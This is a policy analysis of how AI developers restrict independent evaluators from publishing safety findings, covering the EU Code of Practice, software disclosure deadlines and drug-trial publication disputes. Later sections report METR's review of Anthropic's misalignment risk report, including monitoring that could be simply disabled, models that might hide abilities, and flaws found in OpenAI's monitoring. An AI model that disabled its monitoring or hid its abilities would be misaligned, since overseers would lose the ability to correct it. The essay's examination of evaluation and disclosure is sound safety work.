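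The exception should rarely apply to less extreme misuse. If Measure 3.5 covered the researcher who found the short-story trick for insurance fraud, the company could make her wait 30 business days before publishing. Ordinary insurance fraud is hard to describe as a systemic risk, so after that she could probably publish both the trick and its success rate without permission, unlike an assessor under OpenAI's Supplier wording.

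Some findings may never become safe to publish. If a company has released a model's weights, it cannot repair copies already downloaded, so an attack on those copies will keep working. The Code sets no maximum for the longer delay and does not specify who decides whether it is necessary. The company will presumably decide first, and an evaluator who disagrees must wait or risk losing her protection. It would be fairer to require the company to explain its reasons to the AI Office and set a new date.

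### Assessors who test before release

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories promise that qualified independent external evaluators, in addition to the company's own staff, will test a model for systemic risks before its release. A company can skip outside testing only if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

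These assessors need good information security and expertise in the relevant risk. They must also agree to protect commercially confidential information if they need access to it. These terms differ from those for testing after release in ways that affect publication.

| | After release (Measure 3.5) | Before release (Appendix 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| What the company may do with test records | Store and analyse them to assess and reduce systemic risk | Store or analyse them only with the evaluator's express permission |
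| Promise not to retaliate | Yes, on five conditions | None stated |
| Limit on delaying publication | 30 business days, with exceptions | None stated |

An assessor who tests a model before release could argue that the ban on retaliation in Measure 3.5 covers her. The measure refers to "independent external evaluators", the same phrase that Appendix 3.5 uses, and the Code's terms are meant to be interpreted in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. But Measure 3.5 grants access "to facilitate post-market monitoring", which the glossary defines as monitoring after a model goes on sale. The drafters also repeated a limit on using test records in the appendix, in a stricter form, and could easily have repeated the ban on retaliation but did not. The more natural reading is that the ban does not cover pre-release work. An assessor who continues testing after the launch might gain protection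 for that later work.

Measure 7.4, which covers pre-release assessors, is weaker. Before a company releases a model, it must normally send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The company includes any available reports from its external evaluators, as far as this respects existing confidentiality obligations and lets the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings".

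That phrase suggests that the drafters expected assessors to control their own publications. But it appears in a rule about what a company puts in its own report, and it may mean only that the company should not publish an assessor's work for her. The rule also leaves existing confidentiality obligations in place. OpenAI could argue that its approval right is one of these obligations, and an assessor who had signed the Supplier wording would have trouble using Measure 7.4 to avoid it.

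The glossary might give an evaluator a stronger argument. It counts her as independent only if she is free from the company's control "in reaching conclusions", including through contractual safeguards. A contract that lets the company stop her from publishing her conclusions seems to conflict with the spirit of this definition. The company would reply that she may conclude whatever she likes and that it controls only what she publishes. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, would remove that distinction by having companies rely on evaluators who "maintain full editorial control".

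The regulator receives more information than the public. A Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and the company may redact it only where national security law requires. If an assessor gives the company an alarming result, it should therefore reach the AI Office even if the company refuses to let her publish it. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information.

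### Objections from developers

Developers' best-known objections concern the Code as a whole. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Kent Walker, his counterpart at Google, said the company would sign but warned about requirements that slow approvals or expose trade secrets.

Meta's complaint has some merit when applied to Measure 3.5, because Article 55 does not expressly require a company to give outsiders a helpful-only model, let alone to let them publish what they find. The Code is voluntary, and a company that thinks it excessive can demonstrate compliance in another way. That is the usual reply to the complaint, but it is less convincing if refusing to sign brings closer scrutiny.

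Google's concern about trade secrets applies most strongly to reasoning traces, which might reveal how a company trained its model. Measure 3.5 partly addresses this by letting the company host the model itself, impose security measures and give fewer people access to the most sensitive versions. The time limit on delaying publication has no explicit exception for trade secrets, which looks like a gap from a developer's point of view. But other parts of the Code preserve confidentiality obligations that EU law requires, so a company could probably still stop an evaluator from publishing a genuine trade secret.

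Cost is a weaker objection. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Giving some researchers free use of a model is a small expense for such companies. The drafters also acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. Anthropic, which faces the same costs, supported the Code because it thinks the public needs to see how companies handle safety, though it also wanted companies to stay agile.

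### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The fines are for breaches of the Act, so a company would not automatically be fined for suing an evaluator. But suing would make it harder for the company to use the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act.

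The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered independent external evaluations (Appendix 3.5) and monitoring after release (Measure 3.5). The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

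Outsiders can most easily judge a signatory by reading its criteria for choosing evaluators and its disclosure procedure, both of which Measure 3.5 requires it to publish. The procedure must limit how long the company can delay publication of findings, so a general reporting address is not enough. Anthropic, for instance, says it has several ways of receiving reports of possible security vulnerabilities, but those alone would not meet the requirement.

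The AI Office has begun to work out who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. In July it presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, and in October it published its response to their comments. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Those criteria could affect evaluators who earn most of their income from the companies they test. A score for independence would be more useful if it also reflected who can block a report's publication.

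#### Evaluations by the Commission

Under Article 92 of the Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so it doesn't have to rely on evaluators whom companies choose. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how this works.

The Commission may ask for far more access than Measure 3.5 provides, including a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may also require the company to switch off logging of the evaluation where this is necessary to protect the test. This prevents the company from seeing the prompts and using them to train the model to pass, or to prepare its response before the results arrive.

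When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, which matters because many of the people who know most about testing these models have recently worked with the companies. A provider can object to an expert's appointment but cannot veto it.

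These experts report to a body that can restrict a dangerous model, not to the developer, but they don't gain a right to publish. They must keep business secrets and other sensitive information confidential, and EU rules on professional secrecy also bind them. Reporting to that body may do more good than publishing a paper, but other researchers might learn less from such an evaluation than from one of METR's public reports.

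### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU treats research on social media very differently. Article 40 of its 2022 Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be studying systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections, or how platforms address those risks.

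Researchers apply to a national regulator, not to the company. To get access, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable time after finishing the research. Many AI developers, by contrast, give access only to researchers who accept restrictions on publication.

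The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend a request. It can do so if it does not have the data, or if handing the data over would create significant security weaknesses or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. The platform can therefore contest which data a researcher receives, but Article 40 gives it no right to review or delay the researcher's paper.

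Researchers with a legal right to data have not always been able to get it. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A separate part of Article 40 covers that access.

The Digital Services Act provides data from platforms but does not let anyone test a model without safeguards, so it is not a substitute for Measure 3.5. It can still apply to AI built into a platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Act into X's use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, after sexualised fake images appeared on the site. A researcher studying how such images spread might be able to request X's internal data, and would have to publish her results. To find out which prompts defeat Grok's safeguards, she would need access from xAI.

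The EU could apply parts of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to AI models by letting the AI Office choose the evaluators and requiring them to publish their findings. It would have to exempt working attacks from that requirement, because a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent is more dangerous than anything a study of election posts usually contains.

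## What software security and clinical research show

Software and drug companies have long argued with researchers about publication. In software security, researchers who find flaws have often gained the power to decide when to publish them, and some evidence suggests that this makes companies fix flaws faster. In clinical research, drug companies often kept a right to review or block papers, and one company used it to delay publication of an unfavourable result for years. Both histories support giving an AI developer a limited time to respond but no veto, although safety findings about AI models differ in important ways from software bugs and drug trials.

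### How finders came to set deadlines

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately reports a flaw to the software's maker, or vendor, and publishes it after the vendor has had time to fix it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a government-funded group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such reports since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to two recurring questions: what to do with the information, and who else to tell. Vendors and researchers have often disagreed about the second question.

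For much of the 1990s, CERT/CC usually waited for a fix before publishing a flaw, so a vendor could keep the flaw secret by not fixing it. Some researchers lost patience and posted full details, sometimes with working attack code, on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. This put pressure on vendors, but it also helped criminals attack customers who could not yet protect themselves.

In October 2000 CERT/CC posted a compromise to Bugtraq. CERT/CC (2000) promised to publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It might choose a different date in unusual cases, such as when attackers were already using the flaw or the repair meant changing an established technical standard. According to Government Technology, it still refused to publish exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw in an attack.

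CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still contains the 45-day rule. CERT/CC tells vendors when it plans to publish and will negotiate the date. It generally counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor can't delay the deadline by ignoring CERT/CC's emails. The European code's limit of 30 business days is about as long.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including competitors' software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it (Google Project Zero, 2019). For example, if a vendor releases a fix on day 20, the team publishes on day 50. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team normally publishes without waiting the extra 30 days.

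In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it discloses the existence of a flaw much earlier. Within about a week of each report, it would publish the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date when the 90 days expire, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The aim was to help companies further down the supply chain. A chipmaker might finish a fix in a month, but phone owners remain exposed until each phone manufacturer adds the fix to its own software. A manufacturer that knows about the report can start asking for the fix. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws that the team had reported to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

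Early notices could also help businesses that build on AI models. If a researcher announced that she had reported a safeguard failure in a particular model, a hospital whose chatbot used that model would know to ask the developer about it. An assessor under OpenAI's Supplier wording would need permission to make such an announcement. Some notices would also have to be vague. Attackers learn almost nothing from hearing that someone has found a flaw in an Apple product, but if they heard that someone had extracted nerve-agent instructions from a particular chatbot, they would know it was possible.

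### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

The evidence that publicity makes vendors release patches faster is fairly good but old. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang studied patch releases in the early 2000s and estimated that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. They did not measure the effect of deadlines, but their finding is relevant because a deadline works through the threat of publicity.

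The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted repair times using data shared by the four researchers for 2001 to 2003. It questioned the popular belief that disclosure speeds up repair. The plot and the estimate could both be right. If researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors repair those first, a simple comparison will make secrecy appear to speed up repair. A statistical model can adjust for each flaw's severity, but not for every difference between the flaws people publicise and those they keep quiet.

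Project Zero's own figures also look encouraging. The average time vendors took to fix the vulnerabilities it reported fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly three years to 2021. But vendors may have improved for other reasons, such as larger security teams, and they may respond faster to Google than they would to a graduate student. Repair times also don't measure what users would most want to know, which is how many attacks the deadlines prevented and how many they enabled.

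### OpenAI's rules for flaws in other companies' software

OpenAI now uses its models to look for flaws in other people's software, so it sometimes has to report one and wait for the vendor to act. OpenAI introduced a policy for this in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) and predicted that such disclosure would become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. The rules are in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (22 September 2025).

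Under the policy, OpenAI reports flaws privately and usually publishes them only with the vendor's explicit consent. It does "not commit to strict publication timelines", so a cooperative vendor may get much longer than 90 days. This flexibility seems sensible when an automated system can send dozens of reports to a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project.

But OpenAI can publish without consent in many circumstances, including when there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, when the vendor doesn't respond or hasn't acted "with appropriate diligence", and when publishing is needed to protect users or the public interest. It can also publish if it and the vendor disagree materially about how serious the flaw is. OpenAI decides for itself whether these conditions are met, and it reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether. It also generally stays out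 of other companies' bug bounties, so it avoids having to accept confidentiality rules like its own.

OpenAI is much stricter with people who report flaws to it. Its November 2025 bounty rules require them to get its authorisation before publishing. It says it will work with them on a disclosure timeline once it has a solution or sufficient mitigation in place, so OpenAI controls when those talks can begin.

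OpenAI also generally doesn't reserve an entry in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for flaws on its own servers. A practical reason is that users have nothing to install when a company repairs its own server. But this means OpenAI could repair a serious flaw in ChatGPT without creating a public record that would help outsiders judge how long the repair took.

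If a researcher shows OpenAI how to make one of its agents leak users' passwords and the company does nothing for four months, under the bounty rules she must keep waiting or risk losing her safe harbour. If OpenAI had found the same flaw in another company's product, its outbound policy would let it publish. Every vendor that receives a report from OpenAI could argue, as OpenAI could, that it knows best when its own users are safe. It would be fairer for OpenAI to give researchers the rights it keeps for itself.

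### Model flaws that have no patch

Deadlines work best when a vendor can finish a repair and everyone can tell when it's done. Jailbreaks rarely meet these conditions, because variants of a blocked prompt may keep working, and retraining the model to refuse them may make it refuse harmless requests too. If a developer cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 10%, it has made progress, but it's unclear whether it has fixed the flaw. Project Zero's extra 30 days would be hard to apply to a jailbreak, because the two sides would argue about whether the developer had qualified for them. CERT/CC's rule would be easier to apply, since the 45 days run from the report and don't depend on a repair.

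The case for waiting also depends on who runs the model. When OpenAI changes a model on its own servers, it can protect every user at once, without giving them a month to install an update. A researcher could reasonably give OpenAI less time than a phone manufacturer would need. If a model's weights are published, a delay would mainly protect users who switch to a corrected version.

A single prompt may also defeat several companies' models, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. A researcher who tells only the developer whose access terms she accepted leaves the other developers' users exposed. If she tells all of them, more people can leak the prompt, and the slowest company may ask everyone to wait. CERT/CC handles the same problem in software by telling the affected vendors its publication plans and negotiating with them. A similar coordinator for AI would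 be useful only if researchers' contracts allowed them to contact it. CERT/CC warns people to consider the legal implications of a non-disclosure agreement before they report a vulnerability.

Other safety findings are judgements about risk. If METR concludes that a company's monitoring would probably miss a model that was hiding its abilities, the company can improve the monitoring, but it may disagree with the conclusion. A 90-day wait would not settle that disagreement. The company still needs time, perhaps a week or two, to point out factual errors and trade secrets. Waiting beyond that would mostly help it manage press coverage. These judgements are more like drug trial results, which a company can dispute for years.

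### The Boots thyroid study

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned levothyroxine, a drug for people whose thyroid gland produces too little hormone. Synthroid was the leading brand in a market worth $600 million a year. In 1987 its manufacturer, Flint Laboratories, asked Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to compare it with three competing products. Dong's earlier work had favoured Synthroid, and she and the company both expected the new study to do the same. Under the contract she signed in 1988, her data was "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company.

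Rennie (1997) told the story in *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal JAMA. He worked at UCSF and was an editor at JAMA, which had accepted Dong's paper, so he was hardly neutral, but he drew on letters and memos from the dispute.

By the end of 1990 Dong had found that the four products were equivalent. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years trying to discredit the study. It alleged scores of defects and complained to the university's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. Dong and her colleagues sent Boots their drafts and made numerous changes to accommodate it, in effect giving the company a pre-publication review with no deadline.

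JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994 and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995. A university lawyer had earlier told Dong that the clause was improper but unlikely to cause trouble, because such contracts had never before prevented publication. A new lawyer took the clause more seriously, and the university told the researchers that it would not defend them if Boots sued. Dong withdrew the paper twelve days before the planned publication date. Boots had not sued, and it denied having threatened to.

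Two months later, the chemical company BASF bought Boots's drug business for $1.4 billion. That summer, company employees published the UCSF results without acknowledging the researchers who had done the study. Their paper reached the opposite conclusion from the researchers' and appeared in a journal where its lead author was an associate editor. The researchers still could not publish their own version. An assessor awaiting approval to publish can be in a milder version of this position when OpenAI summarizes the assessor's findings in a system card.

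The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the dispute in April 1996. In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the company, by then called Knoll, that its promotion of Synthroid had broken the law, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Less than three weeks later, Knoll agreed to stop blocking the paper. JAMA published it in April 1997, more than six years after Dong had finished the main study.

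The delay was probably expensive. The researchers estimated that patients would save $356 million a year if half of all levothyroxine prescriptions were generic, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). Over six years that would be more than $2 billion, though nobody knows how many patients would have switched.

Knoll's president said he had stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk. Rennie accepted that one hormone measurement varied between individual patients even though the averages were similar, which might matter to someone changing brands. But Knoll could have raised this in a published reply, as it eventually did in the same issue of JAMA.

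The approval clause did no visible harm for more than six years because nobody tried to publish against the company's wishes. The first lawyer's reassurance relied on companies' past behavior, which did not guarantee how they would act in a dispute. The same objection applies to METR's informal understanding that OpenAI checks only for confidential material.

Confidentiality clauses can also delay warnings about danger. Rennie describes Nancy Olivieri, a doctor who had signed a confidentiality agreement with the maker of a drug that removes excess iron from the body. She came to believe the drug was losing its effect and might endanger patients. She presented her results at a medical meeting although the company tried to stop her, and afterwards feared a lawsuit.

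UCSF did more to defend its researchers in a later case. In September 2000 the drug company Immune Response filed a $7 million legal action against the university after researchers there published negative results from a trial of its experimental AIDS vaccine. The researchers had refused to let the company add its own statistical analyses to their paper, and the company had withheld some of the data. The dispute ended after UCSF filed a counterclaim arguing that the contract allowed publication. Unlike Dong, these researchers had a contract they could rely on and an employer willing to defend them.

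### How common the restrictions are

Such public fights are rare, so they don't show how often sponsors can restrict publication. In 2004, Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed administrators who negotiate trial contracts at 107 of the 122 US medical schools they approached. About 85% would not accept a contract that let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish the results. They agreed much less about other kinds of control. Half would let the sponsor draft the paper, and 24% would let it insert its own statistical analyses, while another 29% were unsure about the latter. Mello called for schools to share more information about their contracts, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* (2005).

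The survey shows what administrators said they would accept, which may differ from what their schools signed. Individual researchers may also be more willing than administrators to give up control. Mello, Studdert and Clarridge surveyed 884 medical school faculty members and found that a relatively large share would accept considerable sponsor control over how results were released. This is a good reason for a university to have a central office check these contracts, which never happened with Dong's.

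Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined trial protocols, the written plans for running a trial. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved them between 2000 and 2003. Of 647 protocols with industry involvement, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of those (86%), the company had a right to reject papers or at least to review them. Another 39 had no restriction, and the other 24 referred to separate documents that Kasenda and colleagues couldn't see.

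The 86% combines company rights to reject with rights to review. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count them separately, but the wording was too ambiguous. Many of the 393 protocols may have given the company only a chance to comment. The researchers also didn't ask investigators whether companies had used their rights, so the study can't show how many papers the companies changed, delayed or stopped.

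Its findings about openness are clearer. The researchers found published papers for 268 of the trials whose agreements they could read, and 197 of those papers didn't mention the agreement. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained a restriction.

A smaller Danish study, *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021), separates kinds of control. It used freedom-of-information requests to get documents for 42 trials with industry involvement. Thirty had publication restrictions. In 13 of the 42, the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments, which is close to an approval right. In 14, they could ignore the comments. For all 30 restricted trials, the documents patients received before agreeing to take part did not mention the restrictions.

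Together with earlier Danish research, these studies suggest that restrictions remained common for nearly two decades.

| Where and when ethics committees approved the trials | Trials in which the sponsor could restrict publication |
|---|---|
| Denmark, 1994–95 | 40 of 44 (91%) |
| Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 2000–03 | 393 of 456 that mentioned an agreement (86%) |
| Denmark, 2004 | 41 of 44 (93%) |
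| Denmark, 2012–13 | 29 of 32 paid for mainly or wholly by industry (91%) |

The samples differ and the newest sample is more than a decade old, so the table can't show how common restrictions are today. Better evidence may be hard to get because ethics committees and sponsors treat many of these documents as confidential. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements and couldn't publish their detailed data.

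### Reforms and their limits

Medical journals tried to use their power over researchers' careers to protect authors' access to data and control over publication. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents leading journals, revised its guidelines for this purpose in 2001, but contracts were slow to include these protections. In a survey of medical schools that Duke Health reported on the following year, only 1% of contracts at the median school guaranteed authors reporting on multicentre trials independent access to all the data.

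The editors later also required researchers to register trials publicly before starting them. A registered trial can still go unpublished, but outsiders can see that it took place and ask for the results. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many trials to post summary results in a public database, usually within a year of completion. Many sponsors have posted results late or not at all, but those covered by the law can no longer legally withhold results just because they are unfavorable.

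Registration would address a weakness in METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot, which companies could leave silently. If METR had publicly listed the participants before testing began, a withdrawal would have been visible. Companies might then hesitate to join, but perhaps fewer would expect to leave quietly after a bad result.

Another reform is to disclose restrictions rather than ban them. A standard checklist for trial protocols, reproduced in the *Reducing Exposures to Endocrine Disruptors (REED) study*, has an item on plans for sharing results, "including any publication restrictions". Some researchers disclose such restrictions in their protocols. *Efficacy and safety of Lenzumestrocel (Neuronata-R® inj.)*, a 2022 protocol for a trial in patients with motor neurone disease, requires investigators to wait for the sponsor's written approval before presenting their results. A 2026 protocol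 for a spinal treatment, *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham*, bars investigators from publishing without the sponsor's prior written consent. These two protocols can't show how common such clauses are, but they show that some sponsors still use wording much like the sentence Dong signed in 1988.

Disclosure is still useful because a reader who knows that a sponsor could have blocked a paper can be more cautious about a favourable result. METR already gives readers this warning about OpenAI. A rule requiring every AI assessor to do the same would have to override contracts that make their own terms confidential.

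Professional bodies have defended open publication less strongly when they depended on the sponsor. Rennie reports that Knoll provided more than 60% of the American Thyroid Association's commercial sponsorship. The association narrowly rejected a proposal to ask Knoll to release Dong's paper. But at the same meeting, it voted to urge drug companies to remove clauses restricting publication from their contracts, and to urge its members to avoid signing them.

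### Differences between drug trials and model evaluations

Delay makes an AI finding less useful more quickly than it does most drug results. Dong's paper was still useful in 1997 because doctors were prescribing the same hormone as in 1990. People replace AI models much faster, so even the 30 to 90 days that universities commonly allow for a sponsor's review could cover much of the period when a finding would affect which model they choose.

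Publication can also be more dangerous in AI than in clinical research. Nobody could have used Dong's results to hurt anyone, whereas a working jailbreak can help a criminal the day it is published. Trial contracts are therefore a poor guide to how a developer should handle dangerous details, but a better one for the success rates, comparisons and unfavourable conclusions that make up the rest of a safety paper.

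Kasenda and colleagues accept that some temporary restrictions on publishing trial results are reasonable. When many hospitals take part in one trial, for instance, a single hospital that publishes its own patients' results early could mislead people about the trial's overall results. An assessor who publishes results from an unfinished version of a model could cause similar confusion. A developer can fairly ask her to wait for the final version or to state clearly which version she tested, but neither request requires a permanent veto.

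The ethical duty to publish is also stronger in medicine in one respect, because patients in trials accept risks partly to help others. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of medical research ethics, requires researchers to make negative results public as well as positive ones. Most model evaluations don't put volunteers at risk, so the case for publishing their results depends mainly on the interests of people who use the model or could be harmed by it.

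In medicine, regulators and journals could also intervene. The FDA could act against Knoll under existing drug law, and journals could refuse papers from authors who had given up control of their results. AI assessors usually publish reports on their own websites, so no journal editor can demand better contracts on their behalf. They have to ask for those contracts themselves, usually from a company whose next model they hope to test.

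## Effects on AI safety research

Access terms have clearly kept evidence from people who read AI safety reports. In November 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from a study of how fast the company was improving its models. It is much less clear how often access terms stop researchers from starting studies, or how often developers block entire papers. There is almost no evidence about the effects of a reporting duty by itself.

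Disclosure conditions can prevent safety research, or block, delay or weaken its publication. A researcher may give up a jailbreak study because she fears losing her account. If she finishes it, the developer may refuse to let her publish, or she may publish three months late and without her most alarming table. A developer's right to approve publication can cause any of these harms. A duty to report findings to the developer is most likely to discourage her from starting, because she may expect the developer to close her account once it reads her report.

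### Studies that researchers never begin

The best-known study of these obstacles, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024), compared the policies of seven developers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. It covered how outsiders could access each company's main model and whether the company offered a researcher programme, a bug bounty or a safe harbour. It also covered whether the company explained how it enforced its rules, gave users reasons for its decisions and heard appeals.

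"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) concluded that AI companies' terms and enforcement discouraged good-faith safety testing, and that some researchers feared suspension or legal action. It argued that the companies' researcher programmes did not make up for this, because they reached too few people, had too little funding and were not independent of the companies. The fear seems reasonable given how easily a developer can close an account, but the paper did not count the projects that researchers abandoned because of it.

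The best-documented suspension is that of Reid Southen, a film artist whose case later came before the Copyright Office. He was working with the AI critic Gary Marcus to test whether Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films. The bans inconvenienced Southen, but he got around them and finished the study. A doctoral student whose supervisor disliked the idea of evading a ban might have given up, and there would be no record of the abandoned study.

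Some policies have improved since 2024. OpenAI has extended its safe harbour to some research on models, and most leading developers have promised under the EU's code not to retaliate against the evaluators they accept. But OpenAI's usage policies still ban unsolicited safety testing without defining it, so ordinary account holders have reason to worry. Lavinda's 2026 review of ten academic programmes updates part of the comparison, but it covers what the programmes publish about themselves, not how developers treat accounts.

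Bucknall and Trager's 2023 interviews are more direct evidence of lost research, because they recorded projects that researchers had dropped. The researchers could not, for example, retrain a model, see the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, or keep using an old version after the company had replaced it. Those limits would have stopped them even if the company had let them publish anything.

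Hired assessors can also leave studies undone, usually because they run out of time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An assessor with five days will mostly run tests it already has. It can't design a new test for an ability it notices on the third day, or repeat a surprising result often enough to be sure of it. The main danger is a false negative, in which the assessor misses a dangerous ability.

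The EU code promises assessors "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels.

| Level | What the assessor can do with the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the replies | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | See some of the internals, such as output probabilities | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
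| AL3 | Examine all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The access levels are based on published evaluation reports, existing standards, earlier research and discussions with experts. The work did not compare what the same assessor found with different levels of access to one model, so it can't show how many dangerous abilities assessors miss at AL1. It does suggest why an assessor might accept strict confidentiality in return for deeper access, since she may learn far more at AL3 even if she is allowed to publish less of it. The public could gain or lose from that arrangement.

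### Why blocked findings are hard to count

Blocked findings are hard to count because they leave little evidence. The assessor can't describe the result, and her contract may also forbid her to mention that the developer had a right to block it. She may also stay quiet because she wants another contract. Even if she is willing to talk, she may find it hard to say whether the developer suppressed a finding or persuaded her to drop a flawed one.

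Some findings go unreported without a developer refusing anything, because an assessor who expects an objection may leave a paragraph out of her draft or choose a safer question at the start. METR has admitted that its relationships with companies affected how hard it resisted redactions, but few organisations are so candid, and none could quantify the effect.

In medicine, Kasenda and colleagues could compare the plans that ethics committees approved with the papers published later. AI assessors don't have to file a plan with anyone, so outsiders can't tell which evaluations never produced a report.

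The lack of a famous AI case like Betty Dong's is only weak evidence that developers rarely block reports, because her dispute with Boots stayed out of the news for years and developers have only recently begun hiring outside assessors in large numbers.

Partial publication is easier to observe. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research published only a broad summary of the flaws they found in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot in the summer of 2026. They could not disclose what OpenAI redacted, and they had not verified the fixes OpenAI said it had made.

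### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are better evidence of the drawbacks of confidentiality, because METR could tell readers when confidential material had affected its judgement. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a public risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). It gave METR a fuller, private version of the report.

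Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

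Anthropic admitted in the public version that its monitoring did not cover everything its agents did and that there were simple ways to disable it. It described the specific weaknesses only in the private version, to keep them out of search engines and training data. That is a good reason for secrecy, because a future model that had read how to disable its monitoring would be harder to supervise, and the public gains little from knowing the exact method.

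But readers know only that METR became more pessimistic, and can't judge whether the withheld examples would have made them more pessimistic too. The examples might describe a monitor that failed for an afternoon or one that missed serious misbehaviour for months. An outside expert would react very differently to the two, but she can't find out which is closer to the truth. She therefore can't tell METR that it has misunderstood an example or should be far more worried.

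Readers are still better off than if METR had seen only the public version, because they would then probably have overestimated how good the monitoring was. A second assessor with access to the same private material could help further by stating publicly whether it agreed with METR. A few more people would learn of the weaknesses, and everyone else would get a second opinion.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording and a point of method, but none of its conclusions. The review was light, however. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, so the examples that changed their minds were ones Anthropic had chosen to write down, and they could not search the company's records for worse ones.

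### The evidence missing from METR's November report

METR had much deeper access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

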